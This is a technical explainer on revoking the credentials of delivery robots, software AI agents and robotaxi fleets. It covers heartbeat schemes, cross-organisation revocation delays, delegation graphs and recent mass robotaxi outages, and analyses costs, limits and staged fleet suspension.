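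The door needs a stored copy of the depot's public key but no network connection. If the depot stops sending heartbeats, every door refuses its robots after at most

T = W + Δ + ε

where W is the greatest age the door accepts and ε is how far its clock may be slow. The interval Δ appears because the scheme counts age in whole intervals. With W = 30 seconds, Δ = 10 seconds and a clock error of 1 second, the limit is 41 seconds. A clock that is 30 seconds slow raises it to 70.

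The limit holds even if an attacker controls the robot's computer, because the robot can't produce heartbeats itself. But the depot's heartbeat key has to stay secret, because a thief who copied it could produce valid heartbeats until every door had received a new public key, which requires a connection.

The 90-fold reduction in revocation delay that Deochake reports comes from comparing a 40-second limit with access tokens that last an hour. An ordinary certificate that lasted 40 seconds would achieve the same limit and would also work at an offline door. The scheme's advantage over such certificates is that the depot signs one heartbeat for the whole fleet instead of a new certificate for every robot. Each heartbeat is 168 bytes, so sending one to each of 1,000 robots every 10 seconds takes about 17 kB per second in total.

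In the main test, five software agents used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. After Deochake shut down the agent that controlled them, they completed 48 more actions in 11.9 seconds and none after that, which was within the 20-second limit. In another test, 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy lost access within 16 seconds. One agent in a smaller test kept access for 8.16 seconds, slightly over its 8-second limit. None of these agents controlled a physical machine.

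The proof of the limit is also less rigorous than Tamarin's, because Deochake worked it out by hand and has not yet checked it with such a program. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes the scheme as an efficient way to revoke a whole line of agents if its assumptions about heartbeats and clocks fit the system.

Lost heartbeats can shut out honest agents here too. In a simulation where the network lost 10% of heartbeats independently of one another, relying parties wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. The share could be much higher when losses come in bursts. Deochake suggests giving agents heartbeats for the next few intervals in advance, which cut the share to 0.01%. But with three heartbeats in reserve, a robot could continue for another 30 seconds after the depot stopped sending them, which would raise the limit from 40 to 70 seconds.

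Agents can also pass heartbeats to one another. When each simulated agent forwarded them to three others, about 11% of agents never received any, because no chain of contacts reached them. When each forwarded them to five, every agent received them, even when a tenth of the messages were lost.

A fleet operator will more often want to revoke one robot than all of them. Deochake proposes that the depot stop sending heartbeats to that robot. But the heartbeat is the same for every robot, and each robot shows it to every door, so an attacker could copy a fresh one from another robot's traffic. To prevent this, the depot could use a separate heartbeat key for each robot. For 1,000 robots, that would require 100 signatures a second. At about 0.05 milliseconds each on the test computer, they would take only 5 milliseconds of computing time per second.

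## Revocation across several organisations

A delivery robot may need credentials from several companies, and no single company can withdraw them all. When one company revokes its trust in the robot, the others have to find out, discard any stored answers about whether the robot is trusted, and cancel any work already accepted. Until then, the robot may receive no new orders but still be able to open doors.

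### Where a revocation stalls

Suppose that four organisations deal with the robot:

| Organisation | Credential | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Issues the robot's identity certificate | The robot's identity, before software updates |
| Operator | Issues a daily permission to work in its fleet | The identity certificate |
| Cloud planner | Holds the operator's permission to send orders and book doors | The fleet permission |
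| Host building | Issues a two-hour pass for the lobby and the lift | The identity certificate and the planner's booking |

At 14:00 the operator discovers that someone has copied the robot's key. It revokes the fleet permission, and the maker immediately revokes the identity certificate. The planner stops sending orders within seconds, but at the building the revocation stalls in four places:

- *Cache.* At 13:55 the building's server looked up the identity certificate, found it valid and stored the answer for 15 minutes. It won't look again until 14:10.
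- *Open session.* The robot connected to the lift controller at 13:50. The controller checks certificates only when a connection opens, so it accepts commands until this one closes at 14:30.
- *Queued job.* The planner has booked the service entrance for 14:45. The door scheduler checked the booking when it arrived and won't check it again.
- *Delegated permission.* The building issued the two-hour pass at 13:30 because the planner had announced the robot. The pass carries the building's own signature, so it stays valid until 15:30 whatever happens to the operator's permission.

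A thief with the key can get something out of the building until the last of these ends, so the delay is the longest of the four:

T = max(10, 30, 45, 90) = 90 minutes.

To reduce the delay here, the building would have to check the operator's permission each time someone used the pass, since a shorter cache time would make no difference.

Similarly, stopping a software agent or revoking its token doesn't remove a job that another company's queue has already accepted, as Zhu and Wang explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026). In common agent protocols, a cancellation is only a request, and the reply doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

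*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an approval system for AI agents that manage cloud services, with separate commands for suspension and revocation. Suspension, in the paper's narrower sense, blocks new approvals, while revocation blocks actions that have been approved but haven't started. If the building only blocked new bookings, the service entrance would still open at 14:45 for the existing booking.

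### Delivered but not enforced

The operator can easily mistake delivery of the revocation for its effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer queues a signed message about it.
3. The receiving organisation confirms that the message has arrived.
4. The receiving organisation checks and stores the message.
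5. Every gateway concerned, such as a door controller, starts refusing and sends a receipt.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards.

After stage 4, the operator's log shows a successful delivery, but the doors may still open.

The researchers tested this on 16 cloud servers. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways, which controlled access to files and a database. The researchers then blocked only the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver confirmed and stored every revocation, but of 225 calls, 112 reached its gateways, which let them all through. The same thing happened in each of 30 rounds, and again in 30 rounds on a second set of servers. Every call they let through changed a file or a database entry. Once the link worked again, the gateways refused every call.

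The share was about half because one receiver served half the gateways in the test. It is not an estimate of how often such failures happen in practice.

A second delivery route may not help. Liu and colleagues also had a receiver that could poll for messages, but the sender stops holding a message for collection once a receiver has confirmed it. The operator should therefore treat a revocation as pending until each door controller has sent a receipt.

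### When the network splits

If the building loses its connection to the other organisations, it can refuse the robot and lose the service, or accept it and risk obeying a revoked machine. No design avoids both risks. Suppose the connection fails at 14:00 and a robot arrives at 14:05 with a credential that looks valid. The operator may have revoked the credential at 14:01, or it may still be valid. The door has received the same messages in either case, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both. A rule that opens the door will admit the robot even if its credential has been revoked, and a rule that keeps the door shut will turn the robot away even if its credential is valid.

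Expiry times and heartbeats only set how long the door accepts robots before refusing them. A second network connection makes splits rarer, but when both connections fail, the door must still either accept or refuse robots.

The better choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that the machine asking for access has lost its credential, C_a the cost of wrongly accepting it and C_r the cost of wrongly refusing it. Accepting is cheaper on average if

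q < C_r / (C_a + C_r).

Wrongly refusing a robot at a door might cost €20 for a late meal, while wrongly admitting one might cost €20,000 for a burglary. At those costs, the door should stay shut during an outage if more than about one in a thousand of the robots that arrive has a revoked credential. That share is probably higher during outages, because a thief can cut the building's connection.

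For a car that receives a command to brake, the costs are reversed. If obeying a false command costs €200 in delays and ignoring a genuine one costs €200,000 in a crash, the car should brake unless the command is more than 99.9% likely to be false. Braking hard on a motorway could itself cause a crash, so the car should respond to an unverified command by stopping gently.

A car that is braking when the connection fails should keep braking, because releasing the brakes would be a new action based on missing information. The brake controller therefore shouldn't need a valid credential to finish a stop. The car can wait for a new credential check before driving off again.

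The approval system proposed by He and Yu also takes the stakes into account, refusing the more consequential actions when it can't get the current revocation status. It scores each action by how much it affects, how much privilege it adds, how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how uncertain the evidence is. None of these terms measures the harm of refusing. That may be acceptable for a change to a firewall, but a driverless car that used the same score might reject an emergency stop because its consequences were serious. A physical machine needs a second score for the harm of doing nothing.

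### How many commands get through

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates how many unauthorised actions a software agent can carry out after a revocation. Parakhin, a data engineer at Okta, compares four methods. For an agent that performs v actions per unit of time, the limits are:

- v × t_n if the authority pushes the revocation to the agent, where t_n is the network delay;
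- v × (t_n + t_c) if there is a periodic check, where t_c is the time between checks;
- v × L if the permission is a lease of length L;
- n if the permission allows only n uses before the agent has to renew it.

The first three limits grow with the agent's speed, but the fourth doesn't. A faster agent simply uses up its n actions sooner.

The simulation measured time in ticks of no fixed length, and the agent performed 100 actions per tick. The following table also restates the results for a robot that accepts 10 commands per second and travels at 2.2 metres per second, with one tick equal to one second.

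| Method | Simulated actions | Robot commands | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed update, 5-tick delay | 500 | 50 | 11 m |
| Check every 23 ticks | 2,400 | 240 | 53 m |
| 60-tick lease | 6,000 | 600 | 132 m |
| Limit of 50 uses | 50 | 50 | 11 m |

The simulated results match the formulas exactly because the agent acted at a constant rate. They confirm the arithmetic but don't show how a real network behaves. The figure for periodic checks assumes a network delay of only 1 tick. With the 5 ticks that Parakhin assumes for pushed updates, that figure would be 2,800, or 280 commands for the robot.

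The limit of 50 uses allows 1/120 as many actions as the lease, but this compares permissions of very different lengths. At 100 actions per tick, 50 uses last half a tick, and a half-tick lease would also have allowed 50 actions. For a robot that always receives 10 commands a second, a limit of 50 uses works like a 5-second lease. Parakhin concludes that systems performing more than about 10 operations a second should not hold time-limited credentials, but the simulation doesn't rule out very short leases.

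A use limit is more useful when an attacker can change the rate. If a thief raised it from 10 to 1,000 commands a second, a 60-second lease would let through 60,000 commands, while the use limit would still allow only 50. A use limit is weaker against a slow attacker, because 50 uses at one a minute last 50 minutes. In another of Parakhin's simulations, in which ten agents acted about once every two ticks, pushed updates allowed 15 unauthorised actions on average, leases 30 and use limits 32. Combining a lease with a use limit solves this, because the permission then ends after n uses or the time L, whichever comes first.

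The limit of n also applies to each permission separately, so if the planner passes its permission to ten services, each with its own limit of 50, they can send 500 commands in total. The count must be kept somewhere the attacker can't reset it, such as a protected chip. If each offline door keeps its own count, the thief gets a new allowance at every door.

Some commands are also more dangerous than others. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most harmful actions within the limit. For a delivery robot, opening the entrance once may be more dangerous than 50 steering corrections, so doors should have their own, much lower limit.

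*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) measures how long revocation takes to have effect when a broker between AI agents and cloud services checks revocation status every 5 seconds. The broker took at most 5.2 seconds after a revocation, and 2.6 seconds on average, to start refusing all affected requests, including those already in the queue. In the worst case, a robot receiving 10 commands a second through such a broker could still accept 52 commands after the revocation.

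The 5.2 seconds apply only to actions that the broker hasn't yet approved. For each approved action on Amazon's cloud, the broker obtains a temporary credential that lasts at least 15 minutes. If someone stole that credential, it could stay usable until it expired, though only for a narrow set of actions. The broker also revokes by raising a single counter, which invalidates every waiting approval. In a building that several operators share, one stolen key would force all their robots to obtain new approvals, unless each operator had its own counter.

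When the researchers simulated a network split, the broker refused every request once its stored status was 5 seconds old. A building with the same setting would shut out all robots after 5 seconds without a connection.

The broker typically adds 137 milliseconds to an action on Amazon's cloud, and He and Yu consider it unsuitable for fast control loops. At 10 commands a second, a robot has only 100 milliseconds for each. It makes more sense for the broker to check once per task, such as before the robot enters a building, and to leave steering and braking to the robot's own controller.

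All of these tests used software services or simulations, so they don't include the delay that a physical robot adds. After a revocation, the robot may still be carrying out the last command it accepted, such as a command to drive to the lift.

### Cancelling one permission among many

Organisations often pass permissions on, so the operator needs to know who else loses access when it cancels one. Suppose the operator authorises both the planner and a maintenance firm. Both authorise the same booking service, which authorises a software agent that opens the building's doors. The operator then wants to cancel the permission the planner gave the booking service.

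Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose access:

T = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

G is the network of permissions, and e is the cancelled permission. Reach(G) is every party connected to the original authority by an unbroken chain of permissions, and the backslash means "except". In the example, the booking service and the door agent can still trace their authority through the maintenance firm, so neither should lose it.

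A simple system would wrongly revoke every permission below the cancelled one, leaving the maintenance staff without access. A system can also revoke too little. If the planner is the booking service's only source of authority, the cancellation should remove access from both the service and the door agent. But if the operator's system can cancel only what is in its own records, the door agent at the building will keep its access.

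Simultaneous cancellations can also cause errors. If the operator cancels the permissions the booking service received from both the planner and the maintenance firm, no access should remain. But a system that considers each cancellation separately finds the other permission still in place each time, so it revokes nobody's access. It has to remove both permissions from the network before it works out who has lost access.

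The researchers replayed 500 recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a software framework for AI agents. Their method preserved the agent's authority in all 320 cases where the simple system would have cut off an agent that still had another source of authority. In randomly generated networks, the simple system revoked too much for 63.5% to 100% of the cancelled permissions, depending on how the researchers chose which permissions to cancel. They designed these networks to contain many shared agents, so the error would probably be less common where most permissions have only one source.

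Under the formula, any one surviving chain is enough to preserve the robot's access. A building may instead require approval from both the maker and the operator, so losing either should end access. Zhu and Wang allow for this by recording every minimal combination of approvals that is enough. For example, a door permission might need the maker and the operator, or the maker and the maintenance firm. The permission ends if the maker withdraws, since both combinations include the maker. If the operator withdraws, it can continue only after an explicit switch to the second combination.

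If a key is stolen, however, the thief can use every permission attached to it, so the organisations have to revoke all of them, even those with another valid source.

### Proving that the cancellation is complete

The operator may also need evidence that no old permission can still open a door. Zhu and Wang describe a procedure that produces a signed certificate of this. For the robot, it would work roughly as follows:

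1. The operator retires the current version of its permission, so nobody can issue anything new under it.
2. Each organisation installs a barrier where actions take effect, such as in the door controller. The barrier refuses anything that depends on the retired version.
3. Each organisation accounts for the jobs, sessions and passes it accepted before the barrier, and signs a report.
4. A verifier compares the reports and checks that every job one organisation handed over appears in the records of the organisation that received it.

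The last check is necessary because every report can be true while a job is still in transit. The planner may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a booking, and the building may report an empty incoming queue just before the booking arrives and the door opens.

There are three possible verdicts: the old permission has no remaining effect, it still has some, or the evidence is insufficient. Waiting longer never changes the third verdict to the first. If a lift controller can't report its queue, install a barrier or let old permissions expire, the evidence remains insufficient.

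In the researchers' software tests, a scheduled action still took effect in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in one run that only retired the permission. Barriers blocked the action in all four runs that used them, including one after a restart. The suite had only 17 cases and involved no outside provider, so it shows that the logic works but not how well it would work across four companies' real systems.

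Liu, Yu and Zhang also check whether any forbidden action took effect. Their monitor reports a revocation as complete only when every gateway has sent a receipt and an independent record shows that no such action took effect during a fixed period. A late receipt does not cancel an earlier violation. In their eight test cases, only one revocation was complete. A rule that relied on stored messages wrongly reported completion in all seven of the others, a rule that relied on receipts did so in five, and the monitor did so in none.

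For the delivery robot, the equivalent evidence would be the records of door and lift movements after 14:00. These would cover only the listed doors and the period that someone had checked, and they wouldn't show whether the robot itself had stopped. Zhu and Wang expressly exclude physical movement from their certificate, so the operator has to confirm separately that the robot has stopped.

### Shared ledgers

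Some researchers propose replacing the separate authorities with a shared ledger, a database that several organisations keep copies of. The organisations agree on each new entry, and none of them can secretly change an old one. With decentralised identity, the ledger stores a vehicle's identifier and public key, so other vehicles don't have to rely on a single certification authority.

A ledger could give the robot's maker, its operator, the planner and the building one shared record of revocations. The building wouldn't have to find and download a separate list from every robot maker, and the operator couldn't backdate a key's revocation. The organisations would still have to agree on who may revoke what. A ledger also doesn't cancel a queued job or close an open session.

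*Zero Trust-based Decentralized Identity Management System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yousseef, Satam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on the ledger software Hyperledger Iroha. Before two vehicles exchange data, each looks up the other's public key on the ledger, and they then agree on a secret key for their messages. The published steps don't include a later lookup, so a vehicle whose credential was revoked during the conversation could apparently continue it.

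The identity data makes the radio messages longer. The researchers simulated the effect for two kinds of vehicle radio: LTE-V2X, which uses mobile phone technology, and DSRC, which is related to Wi-Fi. They compared messages of 1,670 bytes, the average in their system, with messages of 90 bytes, the shortest.

| Effect of the longer messages | LTE-V2X | DSRC |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer messages received, city | About 7.5% | About 16% |
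| Fewer messages received, motorway with 300 vehicles per km | 29% | 72% |
| Increase in the age of data | Under 0.06 s | Under 0.3 s |

With LTE-V2X, the radio channel was also up to 11% busier. DSRC did worse because a vehicle waits for a free channel before sending, and longer messages occupy the channel for longer.

Yousseef and colleagues call the overhead minimal, which is reasonable for LTE-V2X in the city but not for the motorway. At the simulated average speed of 120 km/h, a vehicle travels 10 metres in 0.3 seconds, and losing 72% of messages would leave very few for avoiding collisions. The comparison may also overstate the overhead of a ledger. Ordinary vehicle certificates need more than 90 bytes too, and the simulation used long messages throughout, although vehicles need to exchange most of the identity data only at the start.

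The paper promises fast revocation but doesn't report how long it takes. The delay would be

T = t_a + t_c + t_s

where t_a is the time the organisations need to agree on the entry, t_c the time until the relying party's copy of the ledger catches up, and t_s the greatest age of a stored answer that it accepts. Hyperledger Iroha is designed to agree quickly, but its copies become consistent only eventually, so one of them can be out of date when a vehicle asks. If the building is offline, t_c lasts at least as long as the outage.

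## What happens when a whole fleet stops

Other drivers can go round a single driverless taxi that has stopped in traffic until a crew collects it, but a hundred stopped at once can block the detours and delay the crews. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had many cars stuck at the same time in San Francisco in December 2025 and again in July 2026. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had a similar failure in Wuhan in March 2026.

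### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut the power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Most of the following times come from a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission by Waymo (2026):

- *12:00:* The first traffic lights fail. Waymo's cars treat them as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns, and have few problems.
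- *15:00:* Waymo starts calling cars back because some of its own facilities have lost power.
- *17:00:* The cars send far more requests for remote confirmation than usual, and the answers take longer.
- *17:46:* Mayor Daniel Lurie sends a text message that a Waymo is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, the first of five messages in three hours (Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis*).
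- *17:55:* Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and return of its cars.
- *Sunday afternoon:* Service resumes, except where the power is still out. Tow-truck operators had spent hours removing cars, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. The authority also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops rather than cars, since the same car could stop several times. Waymo says some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

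The number of stops also doesn't measure the harm they did. Waymo told the commission that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). SFCTA counts at least three. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

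### How the remote staff fell behind

A Waymo car at a dark traffic light sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks early on, when it had fewer cars. Waymo's product director told city supervisors that the problem grew as the blackout continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

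Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote staff it has per car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 10 minutes, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The operator then needs at least

800 / 10 × 0.5 = 40 people

to answer 80 requests a minute. In practice it needs a few more, because requests arrive at random and 40 people who are always busy can't catch up after a cluster.

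Now the cars need help three times as often, once every 200 seconds of driving. They send up to 240 requests a minute, but the staff can still answer only 80. The backlog at first grows by about 160 requests a minute, and within two minutes a new request waits more than two minutes for an answer.

Because a waiting car sends no new requests, the backlog levels off when the cars still moving send 80 requests a minute. At that point, about 267 cars are moving, 40 are receiving an answer and 493 are waiting. Two thirds of the fleet is then standing still, mostly at junctions, and each request takes almost 7 minutes. The fleet gets close to this state within about 10 minutes. To keep up at this rate, the operator would need 120 people or would have to take about 500 cars off the road.

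A real backlog can be worse than this. Pictures of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others, and in that situation the operator may have to free particular cars first, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing a car at the back of a line doesn't help while the cars ahead are stuck. The same analysis suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have lengthened the delays beyond what a staff shortage would explain.

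The backlog is well established, since Waymo has acknowledged it in its filing and at a public hearing. It is less clear whether the mobile phone network contributed to the delays. Axios reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which would have slowed or blocked requests, but in its filing Waymo attributes the delays only to the number of requests.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send these requests less often. The alert should save time, because about 55 minutes passed between the start of the spike and the suspension. But the alert is designed for power cuts, and another kind of emergency might trigger different requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco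 Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

In Wuhan, Baidu's robotaxis stopped on major roads with their hazard lights flashing, some in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated expressways (TechNode, 2026). A traffic officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* said at least 100 cars were affected. A later commentary, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), puts the number at 80 to 100.

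- *31 March, 20:57:* Police receive the first reports of blocked roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).
- *1 April, early morning:* Police suspect a system failure and report no injuries.
- *1 April, later:* Apollo Go's customer service confirms that it has suspended all rides in the city, although some early reports had described the service as running again.
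- *2 April:* An official at the city's transport bureau says that it is investigating the cause and will publish the result.
- *Early August:* Passengers can call cars again in three districts, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports.

Some passengers were stuck for almost two hours. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026), one of them told Wang that nobody answered his calls to customer service while he was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. Other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars. According to ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026), the authorities found one driver and the robotaxi he had hit jointly liable.

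The public still does not know the final cause. In September, FintecDaily (2026) reported that Apollo Go had disclosed neither what triggered the failure nor what it had fixed. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) summarises Baidu's results of 16 November, which describe Apollo Go's safety record as excellent, but the summary gives no cause for the outage either.

Most of the evidence points to a problem with the connection between the cars and Baidu's servers. An automated message in one car attributed the stop to a "network issue", and a customer-service employee gave another passenger the same explanation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considers a communication failure more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars stopped at once. The July commentary presents a lost cloud connection as the cause but cites no official finding. Even a correct message may describe only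 a symptom, since a server that has crashed or is rejecting the cars' certificates can look like a network fault from inside the car.

### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

On Independence Day, Waymo's cars got stuck in the traffic around the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens stalled. More than 30 of them blocked the show's only parking area for hours, according to KQED (2026). Lines of Waymos also held up shuttles and city buses (The Frisc).

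The published accounts give the order of events but few exact times. Crowds and road closures slowed traffic, and several self-driving cars ran out of battery while waiting in it. Crews then had to tow the cars (ALT 98.7 FM, *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die*, 2026). One driver waited close to two hours before crews removed the disabled robotaxis in front of him (EVwire).

Waymo attributed the congestion to heavy traffic and unplanned road closures. That explains why the cars were stuck, but not why some had too little charge to wait. A stationary electric car keeps using power for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. The time it can wait and still reach a charger is

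t_wait = (E − e × D) / P

where E is the energy left in the battery, e the energy it needs per kilometre, D the distance to the charger and P the power it uses while standing. With illustrative values of 12 kWh left, 0.25 kWh per kilometre, 10 km to go and 3 kW of standing power, the car can wait for about 3 hours and 10 minutes. With 4 kWh left, it has only half an hour. An operator could use this limit to keep cars with a low charge away from large events.

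### Why safe stops can be dangerous together

When a driverless car's software can't determine whether to go at a dark junction, stopping is probably right. The software compares the risk of waiting with the risk of driving on, and one waiting car does little harm. The risk of waiting is greater when hundreds of cars stop, but each car's software may still assess its own stop as an isolated one.

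Emergency vehicles show the effect most clearly. Suppose a fire engine has to pass 15 junctions, and stopped cars block each junction independently with a probability of 1%. The chance of meeting at least one blocked junction is

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%.

If the cars block 5% of junctions, the chance rises to 54%. The driver also has fewer ways round, because the parallel streets are just as likely to be blocked.

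Passengers are also in more danger because they may wait longer for help. Recovery services have enough crews for a few breakdowns a day. If 10 crews each need 20 minutes per car, they can clear one breakdown in 20 minutes but need 3 hours and 20 minutes to clear 100. The crews may also get stuck in the jam. On an elevated road, a passenger can either wait in a car that others might hit or get out among moving traffic.

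City officials said at the San Francisco hearing that firefighters and police should not have to move the cars, and Waymo's representatives agreed. In one case, Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond to the city's emergency services. An operator therefore needs enough staff to respond when many vehicles fail at once, not just enough for an average day.

### Common causes

An operator that counts only separate breakdowns can easily underestimate the risk of many vehicles failing at once. If each of 1,000 cars breaks down independently once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance that 100 or more fail in the same hour is less than 1 in 10²⁵⁰. But if all the cars depend on a cloud service that fails once every two years, the whole fleet can stop that often, in what engineers call a common-cause failure.

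An operator can learn little about this risk from single breakdowns. If the 1,000 cars run continuously for a year, the operator sees about 876 breakdowns and can estimate their rate to within about 7%. If the cloud service doesn't fail in that year, its failure rate could still be as high as three a year, at the 95% confidence level. Adding cars doesn't narrow this range, because they all share the same service.

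A car with two radios can still lose its connection, because a fire at one substation may cut power to the masts of both mobile networks. According to the commentary on Wuhan, China has completed the approval draft of a mandatory standard that would require driving systems to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance on their own.

Cars that share a software version can all fail at once. Operators can limit this by installing an update in 1% of the fleet first, but the trial might miss a fault that appears only under rare conditions. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but a problem arose when many cars needed them at the same time.

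An expired certificate can stop a fleet even when nothing is wrong with the cars. If the operator renews the cars' certificates at different times of day, a failed renewal affects only a few cars at first. But all of those certificates depend on an intermediate certificate with a single expiry date. If nobody replaces it in time, every relying party that checks the whole chain rejects every car as soon as it expires. The operator should therefore distribute the new intermediate certificate weeks early and accept both the old and new ones during the changeover.

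Protection against stolen keys can add another way for a whole fleet to fail at once. In the self-revocation scheme by Scopelliti and colleagues, a chip disables its keys if a message is too far ahead of the last heartbeat the chip received. If the authority's server were down for longer than this window, its first new heartbeat could disable the keys of every car. The authority would need a separate recovery procedure, or a short server failure would leave the whole fleet without credentials.

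### Suspending a fleet in stages

An operator that has to withdraw a whole fleet can usually avoid a mass stop by doing it in stages:

1. *Refuse new trips.* Cars without passengers park or drive to a depot.
2. *Finish current trips.* If a trip is long, the car takes its passengers to the nearest place where they can get out safely.
3. *Clear the critical places.* The cars leave junctions, level crossings, tunnels and routes for emergency vehicles.
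4. *Stop.* The cars park out of traffic and stay there until the operator collects them or lets them return.

Waymo took some of these steps during the December blackout. It paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. But by then many cars were waiting at junctions.

The queue example shows why starting early matters. If the last passengers get out at an even rate over 15 minutes and each car then parks without help, the fleet shrinks from 800 active cars to 300 in just over 9 minutes, and the 40 remote employees can then keep up even with the tripled rate of requests. The return to the depot has to be slower, because a gate that admits 4 cars a minute needs 3 hours and 20 minutes for all 800, and cars that set off together would create another jam.

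The stages also have to work without a connection. If the cloud service has failed, it can't send the cars a command to park, so every car needs the instructions and a time limit stored on board, and enough charge to follow the instructions.

The operator can build the same sequence into the cars' credentials by giving them separate permissions to accept passengers and to drive. It revokes the first immediately and lets the second expire after, say, 20 minutes, so the cars have time to park.

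### When an immediate stop is right

A staged suspension leaves a compromised vehicle moving. In 15 minutes at 50 km/h, a car under an attacker's control can travel 12.5 km, and the attacker may override the order to park and falsely report that the car has parked. Leaving a car moving is also dangerous if its brakes are failing or its software no longer detects pedestrians.

One way to decide is to compare the harm that each option can be expected to cause. An immediate stop is better if

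h_m × t_p > h_s × t_r

where h_m is the expected harm per minute while the car drives, t_p the time it needs to reach a parking place, h_s the expected harm per minute while it stands in traffic and t_r the time until someone removes it. This assumes that a parked car is harmless.

If parking takes 5 minutes and recovery takes an hour, an immediate stop is right when driving is more than 12 times as dangerous per minute as standing in the lane. If a hundred cars stop together and the last one waits 200 minutes for recovery, driving that car must be more than 40 times as dangerous. The danger from driving must be higher still if the stopped cars block emergency routes, because that makes standing more dangerous. A fault that justifies stopping one car immediately may therefore not justify stopping the whole fleet immediately.

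A staged suspension is enough when the cars can still drive safely, such as when a permit has lapsed, the support centre is overloaded, or a thief has a key that can't be used to steer them. But if an attacker controls the steering, or a new software version makes cars drive into people, the harm from letting them keep moving (h_m) is so high that stopping the whole fleet at once does less harm, even if it causes a traffic jam across the city.

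Often the operator knows only that some cars are affected. It can then immediately stop the cars that show clear signs of compromise, slow the others down and suspend them in stages. A car braking from 20 km/h needs less than a sixth of the distance it needs from 50 km/h. The stop command for the compromised cars must bypass the main computer, because the attacker may control it.

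## Suspension of operating permits by regulators

A regulator that suspends a robotaxi company's permit sends the order to the company. The regulator usually cannot command the cars directly, so they keep operating as before until the company changes their instructions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued such an order in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

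### From a legal order to a change in the cars

An order passes through five steps:

1. *Finding.* The regulator gathers evidence and decides that it has legal grounds to act.
2. *Order.* It notifies the company of what the cars may no longer do, and from when.
3. *Compliance.* The company's staff work out which cars, roads and trips the order covers.
4. *Configuration.* They change the fleet's settings. For a freeway ban, they could mark every freeway as closed in the map that the cars use to plan routes. Each car then has to load the new map, and a car already on a freeway has to leave at the next exit.
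5. *Verification.* Someone checks that the cars really stay off the freeways.

Verifying that every car has complied is probably the weakest step. If 99.9% of a fleet of 4,000 cars have loaded the new map, four cars can still take a freeway. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a quarterly report of the miles each car has driven, but not the kinds of road it used, so the DMV would have to request more detailed records or rely on sightings by the police and the public.

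The permit is a set of documents for people to read. When Waymo asked a second state regulator to approve a larger service area, it attached a map and the DMV's approval letter of November 2025. Restricting such a permit does not invalidate the cars' certificates.

### The freeway restriction on Waymo

The November order followed similar incidents in the spring:

- *18 May 2026:* Seven Waymo cars drive between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo pauses its freeway rides and in June recalls all 3,871 cars for a software update.
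- *29 July:* The cars start returning to freeways, first in Phoenix.
- *5 November:* Three driverless Waymos enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.
- *6 November:* A Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tries to pass highway patrol cars that are holding back traffic.
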